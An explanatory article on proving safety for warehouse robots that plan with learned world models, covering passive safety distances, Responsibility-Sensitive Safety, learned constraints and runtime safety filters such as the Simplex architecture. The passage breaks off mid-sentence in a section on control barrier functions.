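# Formal safety guarantees for warehouse robots that plan with learned world models

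## What is a learned world model, and what does it mean to guarantee safety with one?

A mobile robot is a driverless vehicle that moves goods through a warehouse, often on the same floor as forklifts driven by people. Engineers have long controlled such vehicles with rules and equations of motion that they wrote themselves. A newer approach gives the robot a learned world model, which is trained on data to predict how the surroundings will change if the robot takes a given action. The robot takes the action with the best predicted outcome. A formal safety guarantee for such a robot is a proved statement that it will never do a particular thing, or will do it with at most a stated probability.

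In an example with round numbers chosen for illustration, a robot one metre long drives at 2 m/s past the ends of a row of racks. A forklift is coming down one of the aisles at 3 m/s, hidden by a rack until the robot has almost reached the corner. When the forklift comes into view, it is 6 m from the robot's path, and the robot's front is 2 m from the 1.2 m wide strip of floor that the forklift will cross. If neither vehicle changes speed, the forklift arrives after 2.0 seconds. The robot has to travel 4.2 m before its tail is out of the way, which takes 2.1 seconds, so they collide. If the forklift driver slows to 2 m/s for the corner, the robot gets through with 0.9 seconds to spare. The robot can also stop before it reaches the strip. With a quarter of a second to react and brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second, it comes to rest within 1.5 m.

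So the choice between crossing and braking depends on a prediction about a person. The vehicles involved are dangerous. The National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, reports that 84 US workers died in 2024 in incidents involving forklifts, order pickers or platform trucks. This figure is not a count of robot accidents, and it does not show how often robots and forklifts collide.

### How a robot plans with a learned model

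"World model" has several meanings. The relevant one for a robot comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who describes a world model as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own ..." (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a compact example with two neural networks. The encoder turns a camera image $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, a short list of numbers (192 of them in this case) that stands in for the image. The predictor, or dynamics network, takes the latent state and an action $a_t$ and outputs an estimate of the next latent state:

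$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

Training needs only recorded images and the actions that went with them. It adjusts both networks to shrink the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next real image. With this term alone, the encoder could map every image to the same list, which would make every prediction perfect but the model useless. Maes and colleagues prevent that with a second term that pushes the latent states towards a spread-out, bell-shaped distribution. The whole model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

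To plan, the robot encodes the current image and an image of its goal into latent states. It samples many random action sequences and runs each one through the predictor, feeding every prediction back in as the next input. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted latent state and the goal's latent state, then samples new sequences near the best ones and repeats. This search is called the cross-entropy method. The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions of the best sequence, then takes a new image and plans again, which is called model predictive control. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) describes the same loop for a range of latent models and identifies where errors enter it. Encoder errors produce the wrong latent state for the start or the goal, and prediction errors can accumulate from step to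 step until the planner picks the wrong sequence.

The length of the prediction matters a good deal at the crossing. Suppose each step lasts a quarter of a second. After five steps, or 1.25 seconds, the robot's front is half a metre into the forklift's strip and the forklift is still 2.25 m away. The collision happens at the eighth step, so a five-step prediction misses it. A five-step planner that keeps replanning will detect the collision after 0.75 seconds, but by then the robot is half a metre from the strip and needs 1.5 m to stop.

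Longer predictions take more computation and let errors grow, so planners often keep them short. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the effect of short predictions on robot-arm tasks. With five-step predictions, their models reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only when the target was five to ten steps ahead, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. They then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty, where the learned model achieved 40%. At that distance, the short horizon and the scoring rule limited success, and a more accurate model would hardly have helped.

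The scoring rule raises a separate safety problem. LeWorldModel scores a plan only by how far its predicted final state is from the goal. A predicted crash counts against the plan only if it makes that final state look less like the goal, and no term penalizes hitting a forklift more than arriving late. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes the general point that a world model can predict what might happen but cannot by itself determine what an agent should do. Someone therefore has to specify separately which outcomes the robot must avoid.

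Compare all this with a model written by hand. For a vehicle moving in a straight line, with position $x$, speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and time step $\Delta t$, a simple version is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t.$$

Every symbol in the hand-written model is a physical quantity with a unit. Anyone can check that if the forklift's speed is between 0 and 3 m/s, its front advances by at most 0.75 m in a quarter of a second. A latent state generally has no entry that means "distance to the forklift". Maes and colleagues were able to recover physical quantities from their latent states, but a recovered distance is an estimate with its own error. The learned model's advantage is that, with enough recordings, it might learn that drivers slow down at a particular corner, which the hand-written model leaves out because it includes only a range of speeds.

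### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general scheme for attaching quantitative guarantees to AI systems. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, a precise statement, in logic or mathematics, of what must never happen or may happen only with a stated probability;
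- a verifier, the procedure that checks that the system's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model.

For the crossing, the world model might be the equations above plus limits on speed and braking. The specification might be that the moving robot never touches the forklift. The verifier would have to show that no permitted combination of speeds and braking rates leads to such contact.

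In this scheme, a "world model" is any adequate mathematical description, whether a person wrote it or a network learned it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model that engineers build by hand is at level 4 or 5. Their main worry about learning is that many methods make confident but wrong predictions in situations unlike the training data. They concede that building a model by hand may be impossible where a system deals directly with something as complicated as people. One remedy they suggest is a model that lists a set of behaviours the person might show, instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier then has to check the specification against every behaviour in the set. For the forklift driver, that set could be "any speed from 0 to 3 m/s, changing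 at any moment".

The planner and the verifier also don't have to use the same model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee can hold even if the AI system is uninterpretable, provided the verifier can establish that the system's output meets the specification. A robot could therefore plan with a learned latent model while the verifier checks each plan against a few lines of hand-written mechanics. The verifier could instead work directly on the learned model, but that is much harder to trust.

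Either way, the result has an "if" in it. Here is an example for the crossing:

> A robot that brakes as soon as the forklift comes into view never touches it, provided that the brakes respond within 0.25 seconds and slow the robot by at least 2 m/s every second, and that the forklift stays in its strip.

This is a conditional guarantee, meaning a proved statement that holds only while the listed assumptions about the robot and its surroundings hold. The proof is simple because the 1.5 m stopping distance is less than the 2 m available. The guarantee does not cover an oily floor, a driver who swings wide, or a camera that misses the forklift for half a second. Researchers disagree about how much such a guarantee is worth when the warehouse differs from the model.

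### Proved, proved up to a probability, or observed

Claims of safety come in very different strengths, and people often use the same word, "safe", for all of them.

The strongest kind of guarantee is a proof that covers all modelled behaviour. The statement about the crossing is of this kind. It holds for every forklift speed and for every braking rate above the limit. It involves no probability, and it can fail only if one of its assumptions is false.

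A weaker claim is that the probability of failure is below a proved bound. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a verifier has proved the robot safe according to the model for $n$ steps. The robot is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, this bound is 99.2% over the eight steps of the crossing, but over an hour, or 14,400 steps, it drops below one in a million, which is practically no guarantee. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error of the model as a possible accident, and most errors are harmless. Sifakis puts the failure rate that safety-critical systems have to meet at around $10^{-8}$ per hour and holds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. To prove that rate with this bound, the model would have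 to be wrong less than once in a trillion steps.

The weakest claim is that nothing went wrong in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. In the warehouse, a thousand crossings without a collision would be fairly good evidence that the collision rate is below 0.3% per crossing, because a robot with that rate would pass the test only about one time in twenty. A busy site could reach a thousand crossings quickly.

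A clean test record can support a probability bound, but only if we assume that future crossings will resemble the tested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this assumption can fail on the road, because human drivers may behave more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. Forklift drivers could plausibly do the same with a robot that always gives way. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10 and call a guarantee strong only at level 8 or above. Informal testing is at level 1, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. A proof that failure is impossible according to the model is also at level 9, since it is a bound of zero.

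### Learned models in warehouses in late 2026

Companies already use learned models in working warehouses, though mostly for jobs other than steering a vehicle through mixed traffic.

The largest example is Amazon, which has deployed more than a million robots across over 300 facilities. It introduced a model called DeepFleet to coordinate their movement and credits it with a 10% improvement in the fleet's travel time. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four designs that forecast how a whole fleet will move over a map of discrete floor locations. The best design on most measures has 97 million parameters and was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data. It predicts each robot's next action from the positions of nearby robots, objects and floor locations. In 60-second forecasts, its predicted paths differed from the real ones by 8.7 m on average, even after the best possible alignment in time,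 but its error in the share of time that robots lose to congestion was only 3.4%. The forecasts are useful for anticipating traffic jams but much too coarse for a gap of 2 m, and they were never meant for avoiding collisions. Within the forecasts, a hand-written rule keeps the robots apart by making a robot wait if it tries to enter a location that another has reserved.

Some systems come closer to planning individual physical actions. Dexterity (2026), a robotics company, announced with FedEx in July that its trailer-loading robots would move beyond a pilot site to production at a hub in Hagerstown, Maryland. The robots use a world model, Foresight, to predict the effects of placing packages. Agarwal and Sun (2026) explain in *Dexterity Supercharges Foresight by 17x with NVIDIA* that learned perception feeds an explicit geometric reconstruction of the scene, on which the software enforces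 physical constraints such as contact between boxes. Foresight is therefore not a purely learned latent model. The robots work inside trailers, where there is no cross traffic.

Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reports that the warehouse robotics company Nomagic now uses a vision-language-action model, a network that maps images and instructions to actions, in its picking robots for paying customers. Nomagic says this roughly halved the interventions its robots caused. It also says the model does not reach 99.9% success on its own, and it keeps its older, conventional software around the model to catch errors and enforce safety.

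Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Agility's robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a Georgia site run by the logistics company GXO, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility develops Digit's skills with both conventional control and learned policies. Its deployed robots have worked in safeguarded cells, away from people. The next version, with an independent safety controller for spaces shared with people, should reach its first customers in 2027. GXO also plans to start trials of Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, in 2027. If the trials meet targets for safety and performance, the two companies plan to roll out up to 1,000 robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

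The work closest to the robot at the crossing is still research. *X-MOBILITY* (2024) built navigation on a latent world model and transferred it from simulation to real robots without retraining. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) groups some navigation systems under look-ahead planning. In these systems, the world model generates candidate futures and a separate planner picks the action, which leaves an obvious place to add a safety check. But the real-world trials are small. *NavWAM* (2026), a navigation model that outputs actions along with predicted camera views, had 24 test runs on a physical robot, in four indoor environments.

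## Which safety properties can be written down for a robot among forklifts?

The guarantee for the robot at the crossing holds only while the forklift stays in its strip of floor. If the driver turns out of the strip, the forklift could hit the robot even after the robot has stopped, and no braking rule can prevent that. The robot might avoid the collision by driving away, but a second forklift could be coming from the other side.

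*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes the same point about road traffic. It calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car surrounded by other cars has no such action, and it can be sure of avoiding that position only by never leaving the parking lot. For a warehouse robot, even staying parked is not absolutely safe, because a forklift can still hit it.

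"The robot is never in a collision" is easy to write down, but nobody can prove it without strong assumptions about every driver in the building. A provable safety specification must state which collisions the robot has to prevent and what it may assume about everyone else. In the crossing example, suppose the specification is that the robot never touches the forklift while the robot is moving. The forklift starts 6 m away and has a top speed of 3 m/s, so it can travel at most 3.75 m in the 1.25 seconds the robot needs to react and stop. It cannot reach the robot before the robot stops, wherever the driver steers, so the proof no longer needs the assumption about the strip.

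### Four properties with proofs

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2017), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved four properties of this kind for wheeled robots. They used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which software makes decisions at intervals and the physical state changes continuously between them. Speeds, braking rates and reaction times appear in the proofs as symbols, so each proof covers every robot that fits the model.

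- Static safety: the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. The assumption is that obstacles, such as racks and pillars, never move.
- Passive safety: the robot never touches any obstacle while the robot itself is moving. Obstacles may change speed and direction at any moment, but they never exceed a known top speed.
- Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves a moving obstacle enough room to stop. This takes two more assumptions about the obstacle, a minimum braking rate and a maximum reaction time.
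- Passive orientation safety: the robot is responsible only for obstacles within its field of view, and it must be able to stop inside the area it could see when it chose its path. Obstacles outside that view have to keep clear of the robot until they come into view. Those within it again have a known top speed.

In symbols, passive safety is

$$s \neq 0 \;\rightarrow\; \lVert p - o \rVert > 0,$$

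where $s$ is the robot's speed, $p$ its position and $o$ the nearest point of the obstacle. The arrow means "implies". If the robot is at rest, the formula is true whatever happens next, including a forklift driving into it at full speed. Mitsch and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a collision with a stationary robot is at least a milder one. They also concede that a passively safe robot may stop in a place where the other vehicle can no longer avoid it, which is why they went on to prove the friendly version.

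### The passive safety distance, term by term

Suppose the robot and the forklift are in the same aisle, with more cautious numbers than at the crossing. The robot carries a load at $s = 1.5$ m/s, brakes at $b = 1$ m/s², accelerates at up to $A = 0.5$ m/s² and takes at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s to react. The forklift's top speed is $V = 2.2$ m/s, about 8 km/h. How far apart must they be before the robot may accelerate?

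The robot takes $s/b = 1.5$ seconds to brake to a stop. Its average speed over that time is half its initial speed, so it travels $s^2/(2b) = 1.125$ m.

During those 1.5 seconds the forklift may be driving straight at the robot, which adds $V \cdot s/b = 3.3$ m, by far the largest term.

In the worst case, the robot has just started to accelerate and cannot choose a new action until its reaction time, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s, has passed. It travels $\varepsilon s + A\varepsilon^2/2 = 0.15$ m in that time, and the forklift travels $\varepsilon V = 0.22$ m.

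By then the robot is also slightly faster, by $A\varepsilon = 0.05$ m/s, and has to brake for another 0.05 seconds. Working this out gives the two reaction distances again, multiplied by $A/b$. Here $A/b$ is one half, so the extra is 0.19 m. The sum is

$$d_{\text{passive}} = \frac{s^2}{2b} + V\frac{s}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(s+V)\right) \approx 4.98 \text{ m}.$$

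The forklift's possible movement accounts for 3.63 m of this. Setting $V = 0$ leaves 1.35 m, which is the distance for static safety.

The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if every obstacle is farther away than $d_{\text{passive}}$. Otherwise it must brake or, if it is already at rest, stay there. Mitsch and colleagues prove that this rule suffices by induction over the controller's decisions. They show that while the robot is moving, its distance to every obstacle stays above the sum of the first two terms of $d_{\text{passive}}$. This holds at the start because the robot begins at rest, and no permitted decision can make it false. If the last decision left enough room to stop, the robot can always brake in time. KeYmaera X checked the proof, which also covers curved paths, in about 52,000 steps and four and a half minutes.

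To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance along each axis of the floor plan and use the larger value. This can raise the required straight-line distance to a forklift diagonally ahead to about 7 m.

The formula contains only one fact about the driver, the top speed $V$, and the guarantee no longer holds if a forklift exceeds it. The formula doesn't include how likely the driver is to slow down, although a learned world model might predict this quite well. A wrong guess about the driver's intentions therefore cannot break the guarantee, but the robot has to be as cautious around a careful driver as around a reckless one.

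Passive friendly safety requires room for the forklift to stop as well. Suppose the driver takes up to $\tau = 1$ s to react and the forklift brakes at $b_o = 2$ m/s² or more. The extra distance is

$$\frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V = 1.21 + 2.2 = 3.41 \text{ m},$$

which brings the total to 8.39 m. Mitsch and colleagues prove that the driver can then stop in time by braking in a straight line, without having to swerve. They do not prove that the driver will do so. If a driver has room to stop and doesn't use it, they count the collision as the driver's fault.

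For passive orientation safety, the 4.98 m applies only to obstacles in view. The part of the robot's curved path that lies in view must also be longer than the 1.35 m it needs to stop. With a 90-degree field of view, that rules out curves with a radius below about 0.86 m. In return, the robot no longer has to stop for a forklift close behind it, which makes sense in a one-way aisle. The property is less attractive at a blind corner. If a forklift was out of view behind the rack when the robot chose its path, a collision with it could count as the forklift's fault.

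### What the distances cost in a narrow aisle

Solving the same formulas for $s$ gives a speed limit for each clearance. Mitsch and colleagues calculate this limit for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 s. When the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, the robot may drive at up to 1.48 m/s if the obstacle is stationary, but only 0.77 m/s if the obstacle might move at 1 m/s.

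The forklift in the example is faster and the robot reacts more slowly, so the robot loses more time. To pass the forklift with 1 m of clearance, it has to slow to 0.27 m/s, and it then takes 11 seconds instead of two to cover 3 m. This applies even if the forklift is standing still, since it might set off at any moment. If the driver's seat were known to be empty, the robot could treat the forklift like a rack and pass at 1.27 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues allow a different top speed for each obstacle, but the guarantee would then also depend on the robot correctly detecting an empty seat.

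Under passive friendly safety, the robot must not start moving when a forklift is less than 3.74 m away, so the two can never pass in an aisle 3 m wide. The specification thus amounts to a traffic rule that a robot and a forklift must not use the same aisle at the same time. A site might prefer to impose that rule directly.

Halving the robot's speed shortens the passive distance the most, from 4.98 to 2.38 m. Doubling the braking rate shortens it to 2.68 m, and halving the reaction time only to 4.70 m. Poor grip lengthens it. Mitsch and colleagues proved a version in which the brakes may lose a known fraction of their force, and allowing for a loss of up to one half increases the distance to 9.6 m. The proof can therefore cover an oily floor, but the robot then has to keep the longer distance on dry floors too, unless it can detect the difference.

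A robot that never moves satisfies all these properties, so a useful specification also has to require progress. Guaranteeing progress takes further assumptions about the drivers. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot can get across an intersection without a collision, but they had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed. Otherwise that vehicle could stop in the intersection and block it permanently. Forklift drivers often stop in aisles to pick up pallets, so a warehouse would need a different assumption, such as a maximum stopping time.

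### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Car makers have the same problem at higher speeds, and they would struggle to sell a car that treats every other driver as reckless. To address this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. Under that duty, a driver must take reasonable precautions but need not expect the worst from everyone else.

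Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. Each formula defines a safe distance between two vehicles and a "proper response" when they get closer than that. A driver or robot that fails to respond this way is responsible for any collision that follows.

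Consider the robot following the forklift down the aisle, both at 1.5 m/s. RSS assumes that the vehicle in front brakes no harder than some stated limit, say 3 m/s² for the forklift. The safe distance is the robot's own stopping distance minus the forklift's shortest possible one:

$$d = 1.35 - \frac{1.5^2}{2 \cdot 3} \approx 0.98 \text{ m}.$$

The corresponding passive distance is five times as long, because it allows for a forklift that reverses instantly at 2.2 m/s. If the forklift comes towards the robot, RSS assumes that both vehicles brake. With the reaction time and braking rate used above for the driver, and no further acceleration, the safe distance is 1.35 + 3.41 = 4.76 m. This is 3.63 m shorter than the passive friendly distance, which allows for a driver who starts to react only after the robot has stopped.

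| Specification | What the robot assumes about the forklift | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, following | moves away at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 3 m/s² at most | 0.98 m |
| Static safety | never moves | 1.35 m |
| RSS, head-on | reacts within 1 s and brakes at 2 m/s² or more | 4.76 m |
| Passive safety | moves in any way at up to 2.2 m/s | 4.98 m |
| Passive orientation safety | as for passive safety, if in view; otherwise keeps clear | 4.98 m if in view |
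| Passive friendly safety | moves in any way until the robot has stopped, then reacts and brakes | 8.39 m |

The short following distance is a problem in warehouses because forklifts reverse far more often than cars do. If the forklift in front stops and then backs up, a robot one metre behind it has little chance to get away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a car that suddenly reverses into a parking spot, and suggest that common sense may not blame the driver behind. That may well be right on the road, but in a warehouse, clearing the robot of blame would not prevent the collision.

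At blind corners, RSS is stricter than passive orientation safety. The robot must assume that a vehicle may be behind any obstruction, travelling at any speed up to a reasonable limit, and approach slowly enough to respond safely if one appears. The robot at the crossing meets this standard if it brakes as soon as it sees the forklift.

RSS also covers places without lanes, such as parking lots, which are more like loading areas than highways are. There the robot compares the sets of paths that two vehicles could take, and their distance is safe if the paths stay apart when both brake. These sets depend on limits for how fast a vehicle's turning circle can change. Forklifts turn more tightly than cars, so they would need new limits.

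Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is appealing because it breaks safety down into checkable conditions, with a mathematical proof that following them prevents collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives such a proof in KeYmaera X for braking and accelerating along a lane. But the original theorem guarantees zero collisions only if everyone follows the rules. If someone breaks them, RSS requires the robot to evade if it can do so without endangering others, and otherwise only determines who is responsible. Even assigning responsibility can fail when vehicles block each other's view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car ahead. The driver behind may then hit the stationary car without having broken any rule.

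The assumptions in RSS are also partly social. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the rules as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and notes that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numerical limits. A warehouse operator can set and enforce its own, which is probably easier than agreeing on limits for public roads. For robots that share narrow aisles with forklifts, passive safety still seems the better starting point, since it only requires drivers to keep to a speed limit. RSS would be a reasonable addition for following and for blind corners.

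### Harms that resist a formula

All these specifications concern distances between moving bodies, so they miss many warehouse accidents, such as a load falling off when the robot brakes. A rigid box tips forward if the robot brakes harder than $g \cdot w/h$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $h$ the height of the box's centre of mass and $w$ the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front edge. With $h = 1$ m and $w = 0.2$ m, the limit is just under 2 m/s², so the stronger brakes that almost halved the passive distance would topple this box. However, $w$ and $h$ are seldom known, and the condition doesn't cover loads that aren't rigid, such as a stack of cartons in loose plastic wrap.

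Keeping an exit clear is hard to specify for a different reason, which is that the rule can conflict with passive safety. "Never stand in this zone for more than ten seconds" is easy to write in a logic that includes time. But passive safety may require the robot to stop in that zone when a forklift approaches and to stay there as long as the forklift is near. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority, and the answer is presumably different during a fire alarm.

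Many site rules also depend on what people are doing. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can spot hazards in logistics, includes rules such as keeping one's head and hands inside the cab of a moving forklift, or not lifting more than one person in a cage. These rules are clear to a human reader, but to check them a robot must recognize heads, hands, cabs and cages in camera images, and no equation of motion defines those objects.

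*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in homes. A robot moving a lamp may keep its arm clear of a glass pitcher but still pull the pitcher off the table because the lamp's cord has caught on the handle. A robot that abandons a task halfway may be left holding a full container, so stopping, the safe action in all the proofs above, can be part of the danger. The paper also cites 30 trials of CORE, a system in which a four-legged robot used camera images to work out where it should not go. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from crossing a correct boundary. The sample is small, but it suggests that writing the right rule can be harder than enforcing it.

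### Specifications learned from data

If nobody can write a formula for "the load has toppled", people can still label pictures of it. A classifier, trained on such labels, then takes the place of the formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a small neural network trained together with a learned world model computes a score from the latent state, and the score indicates whether that state counts as a failure. One test case was a circular obstacle of radius 0.5, for which the exact score is known:

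$$\ell(x,y) = x^2 + y^2 - 0.5^2.$$

The score is negative inside the circle and positive outside. No exact score exists for a toppled load, so one is learned instead, with nothing exact to compare it with.

A verifier can then prove at most that the learned score never becomes negative. The load could still tip over if the classifier is wrong, for example about a kind of load that nobody photographed or a carton that has slipped halfway. The planner can make this worse because it searches for actions that score well. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a hundred. If the planner evaluates 300 harmful plans, about three will pass, and it will choose one of them if it is the fastest plan that passed.

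Besides using labels, a robot can try to infer the rules from how skilled drivers behave. If a skilled driver always takes a longer route, the shorter one is probably unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes an early method. It divides the space into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells that is consistent with safe demonstrations and with unsafe alternatives that the program generates itself.

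*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, methods that learn constraints from demonstrations recover the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failure states themselves. If failure means touching a rack, a good driver avoids both touching it and heading for it too fast to brake in time. Neither kind of state appears in the demonstrations, so the methods cannot distinguish them.

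They then tested this in simulation with two versions of a car-like robot, one agile and one sluggish, and about 200 demonstrations of driving around a round obstacle. The learned forbidden region roughly matched the separately computed set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, and both were larger for the sluggish robot.

This makes a learned rule hard to transfer from one machine to another. The robot in the aisle, moving at 1.5 m/s with brakes that slow it at 1 m/s², cannot avoid hitting a rack straight ahead once it is less than 1.125 m away. A learner would infer that distance as the rule from its demonstrations. A robot with brakes twice as strong needs only 0.56 m to stop, so the rule would keep it farther from the rack than necessary. A robot with brakes half as strong needs 2.25 m. If its planner accounts for the weaker brakes, it will stop before the learned boundary,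 which is safe but again too cautious. If it only starts braking at the boundary, it will hit the rack.

The proof also assumes that the demonstrations are safe and cover every safe state. Real forklift drivers satisfy neither condition. A corner they avoid out of habit looks the same in the data as a dangerous one, and a driver who regularly cuts a blind corner without an accident provides evidence that doing so is allowed. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid. This should remove most of the effect of the brakes, but it would not help with a habit that all the drivers share.

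## How can a planner that cannot be verified be kept within proved limits?

It is very hard to prove anything useful about a learned planner. Even a compact world model such as LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, and a proof about them would no longer apply after retraining. Engineers can avoid this problem by placing a safety filter between the planner and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action and, if it could lead to harm, replaces it with one from a simple, trusted fallback controller, which usually just brakes. Only the filter and the fallback controller then need a proof. Mitsch and colleagues intend their distance rules as this kind of "safety net" underneath any control algorithm.

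Fighter aircraft already fly with such a filter. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues use this case to introduce the general design in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The unverified planner in the F-16 was a human, but it could as well have been a neural network. They point out that the filter gets no harder to verify as the planner grows more complex, and that it does not have to be verified again when the planner changes.

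### One control cycle at the crossing

A robot with a safety filter repeats the same steps several times a second:

1. The sensors measure where the robot and the forklift are and how fast they are moving.
2. The planner proposes an action.
3. The filter calculates where the robot would be at the next decision, and checks whether it could still avoid a collision from there.
4. If it could, the motors carry out the planner's action. Otherwise the fallback controller brakes.

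The check has to look ahead because a collision can become unavoidable well before the robot touches anything.

Suppose the robot at the crossing makes a decision every quarter of a second and its brakes act immediately. The learned model predicts that the forklift driver will slow down for the corner, so the planner proposes to keep going at 2 m/s. At the first decision, the robot's front is 2 m from the forklift's strip. After the next step it will be 1.5 m away, and it needs 1 m to stop, so the filter accepts. At the second decision, the robot is 1.5 m away and will be 1 m away after the next step. That is just enough distance to stop, so the filter accepts again, though a real filter would keep a margin.

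At the third decision, the robot is 1 m from the strip, and after another step it could no longer stop in time. The filter can therefore accept the proposal only if the robot is sure to get across before the forklift arrives. Crossing takes 1.6 seconds. If the forklift has kept going at 3 m/s, it is 4.5 m away and will arrive in 1.5 seconds, so the filter rejects the proposal and the robot stops at the edge of the strip. If the driver has slowed to 2 m/s, the forklift is 5 m away. Even if it speeds up to 3 m/s immediately, it needs 1.67 seconds to arrive, so the filter lets the robot cross.

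In both cases, the filter uses the forklift's measured position, its top speed of 3 m/s and the assumption that the forklift stays in its strip. The filter does not use the prediction.

### Simplex and its black-box variant

The oldest general version of this design is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s. It has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that the baseline controller and the decision module are certified in advance, while the advanced controller can be anything.

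The decision module can do its check in two ways. Engineers can calculate in advance the region from which the fallback controller can recover, so the robot only has to look up whether its next state lies inside. Or the robot can simulate the fallback controller in each cycle and see whether it reaches a safe state, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that the precalculated region requires less computation during operation but soon becomes intractable for complicated systems. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its errors grow with the length of the recovery manoeuvre.

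A fallback controller that brakes in a straight line is simple enough to verify, but verification becomes difficult if the robot has to steer clear of several vehicles. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that the fallback controller needn't be verified either. In each cycle, this controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the planner's action and ends in a permanently safe state. The decision module checks the sequence against a model of the vehicles. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the robot continues with the sequence stored earlier.

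The safety proof is a short induction. The robot starts with a safe sequence, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe one, so the robot is always following a safe sequence, however bad the two controllers are. A second theorem shows that the filter never overrides the planner if the planner always leaves a way out, the fallback controller always finds one, and the check always recognizes it.

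Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulation. Twelve robots swapped places across a circle and had to stay more than 1.7 units apart. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and the smallest gap between robots was 1.724 units. In another test, three F-16s steered by neural networks came within 175 feet of each other. With the check added, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. The method also handled fifteen aircraft with a total of 240 state variables.

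These numbers look encouraging for scaling, but the system controlled every vehicle in these tests. A forklift has its own driver, so the robot would have to calculate the reachable set, which is every state the system could be in after a given time under any permitted disturbance. For seven robots with disturbances of at most 0.02 units per step, this calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. A forklift that may go anywhere at up to 2.2 m/s is a much larger disturbance. The calculation needn't take longer, but the set would grow so fast that few plans would pass the check.

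### Control barrier functions

Simplex either accepts an action or replaces it outright. A control barrier function lets the filter make a smaller correction. It is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive or zero where the robot can still stay safe, and negative elsewhere. The filter permits an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

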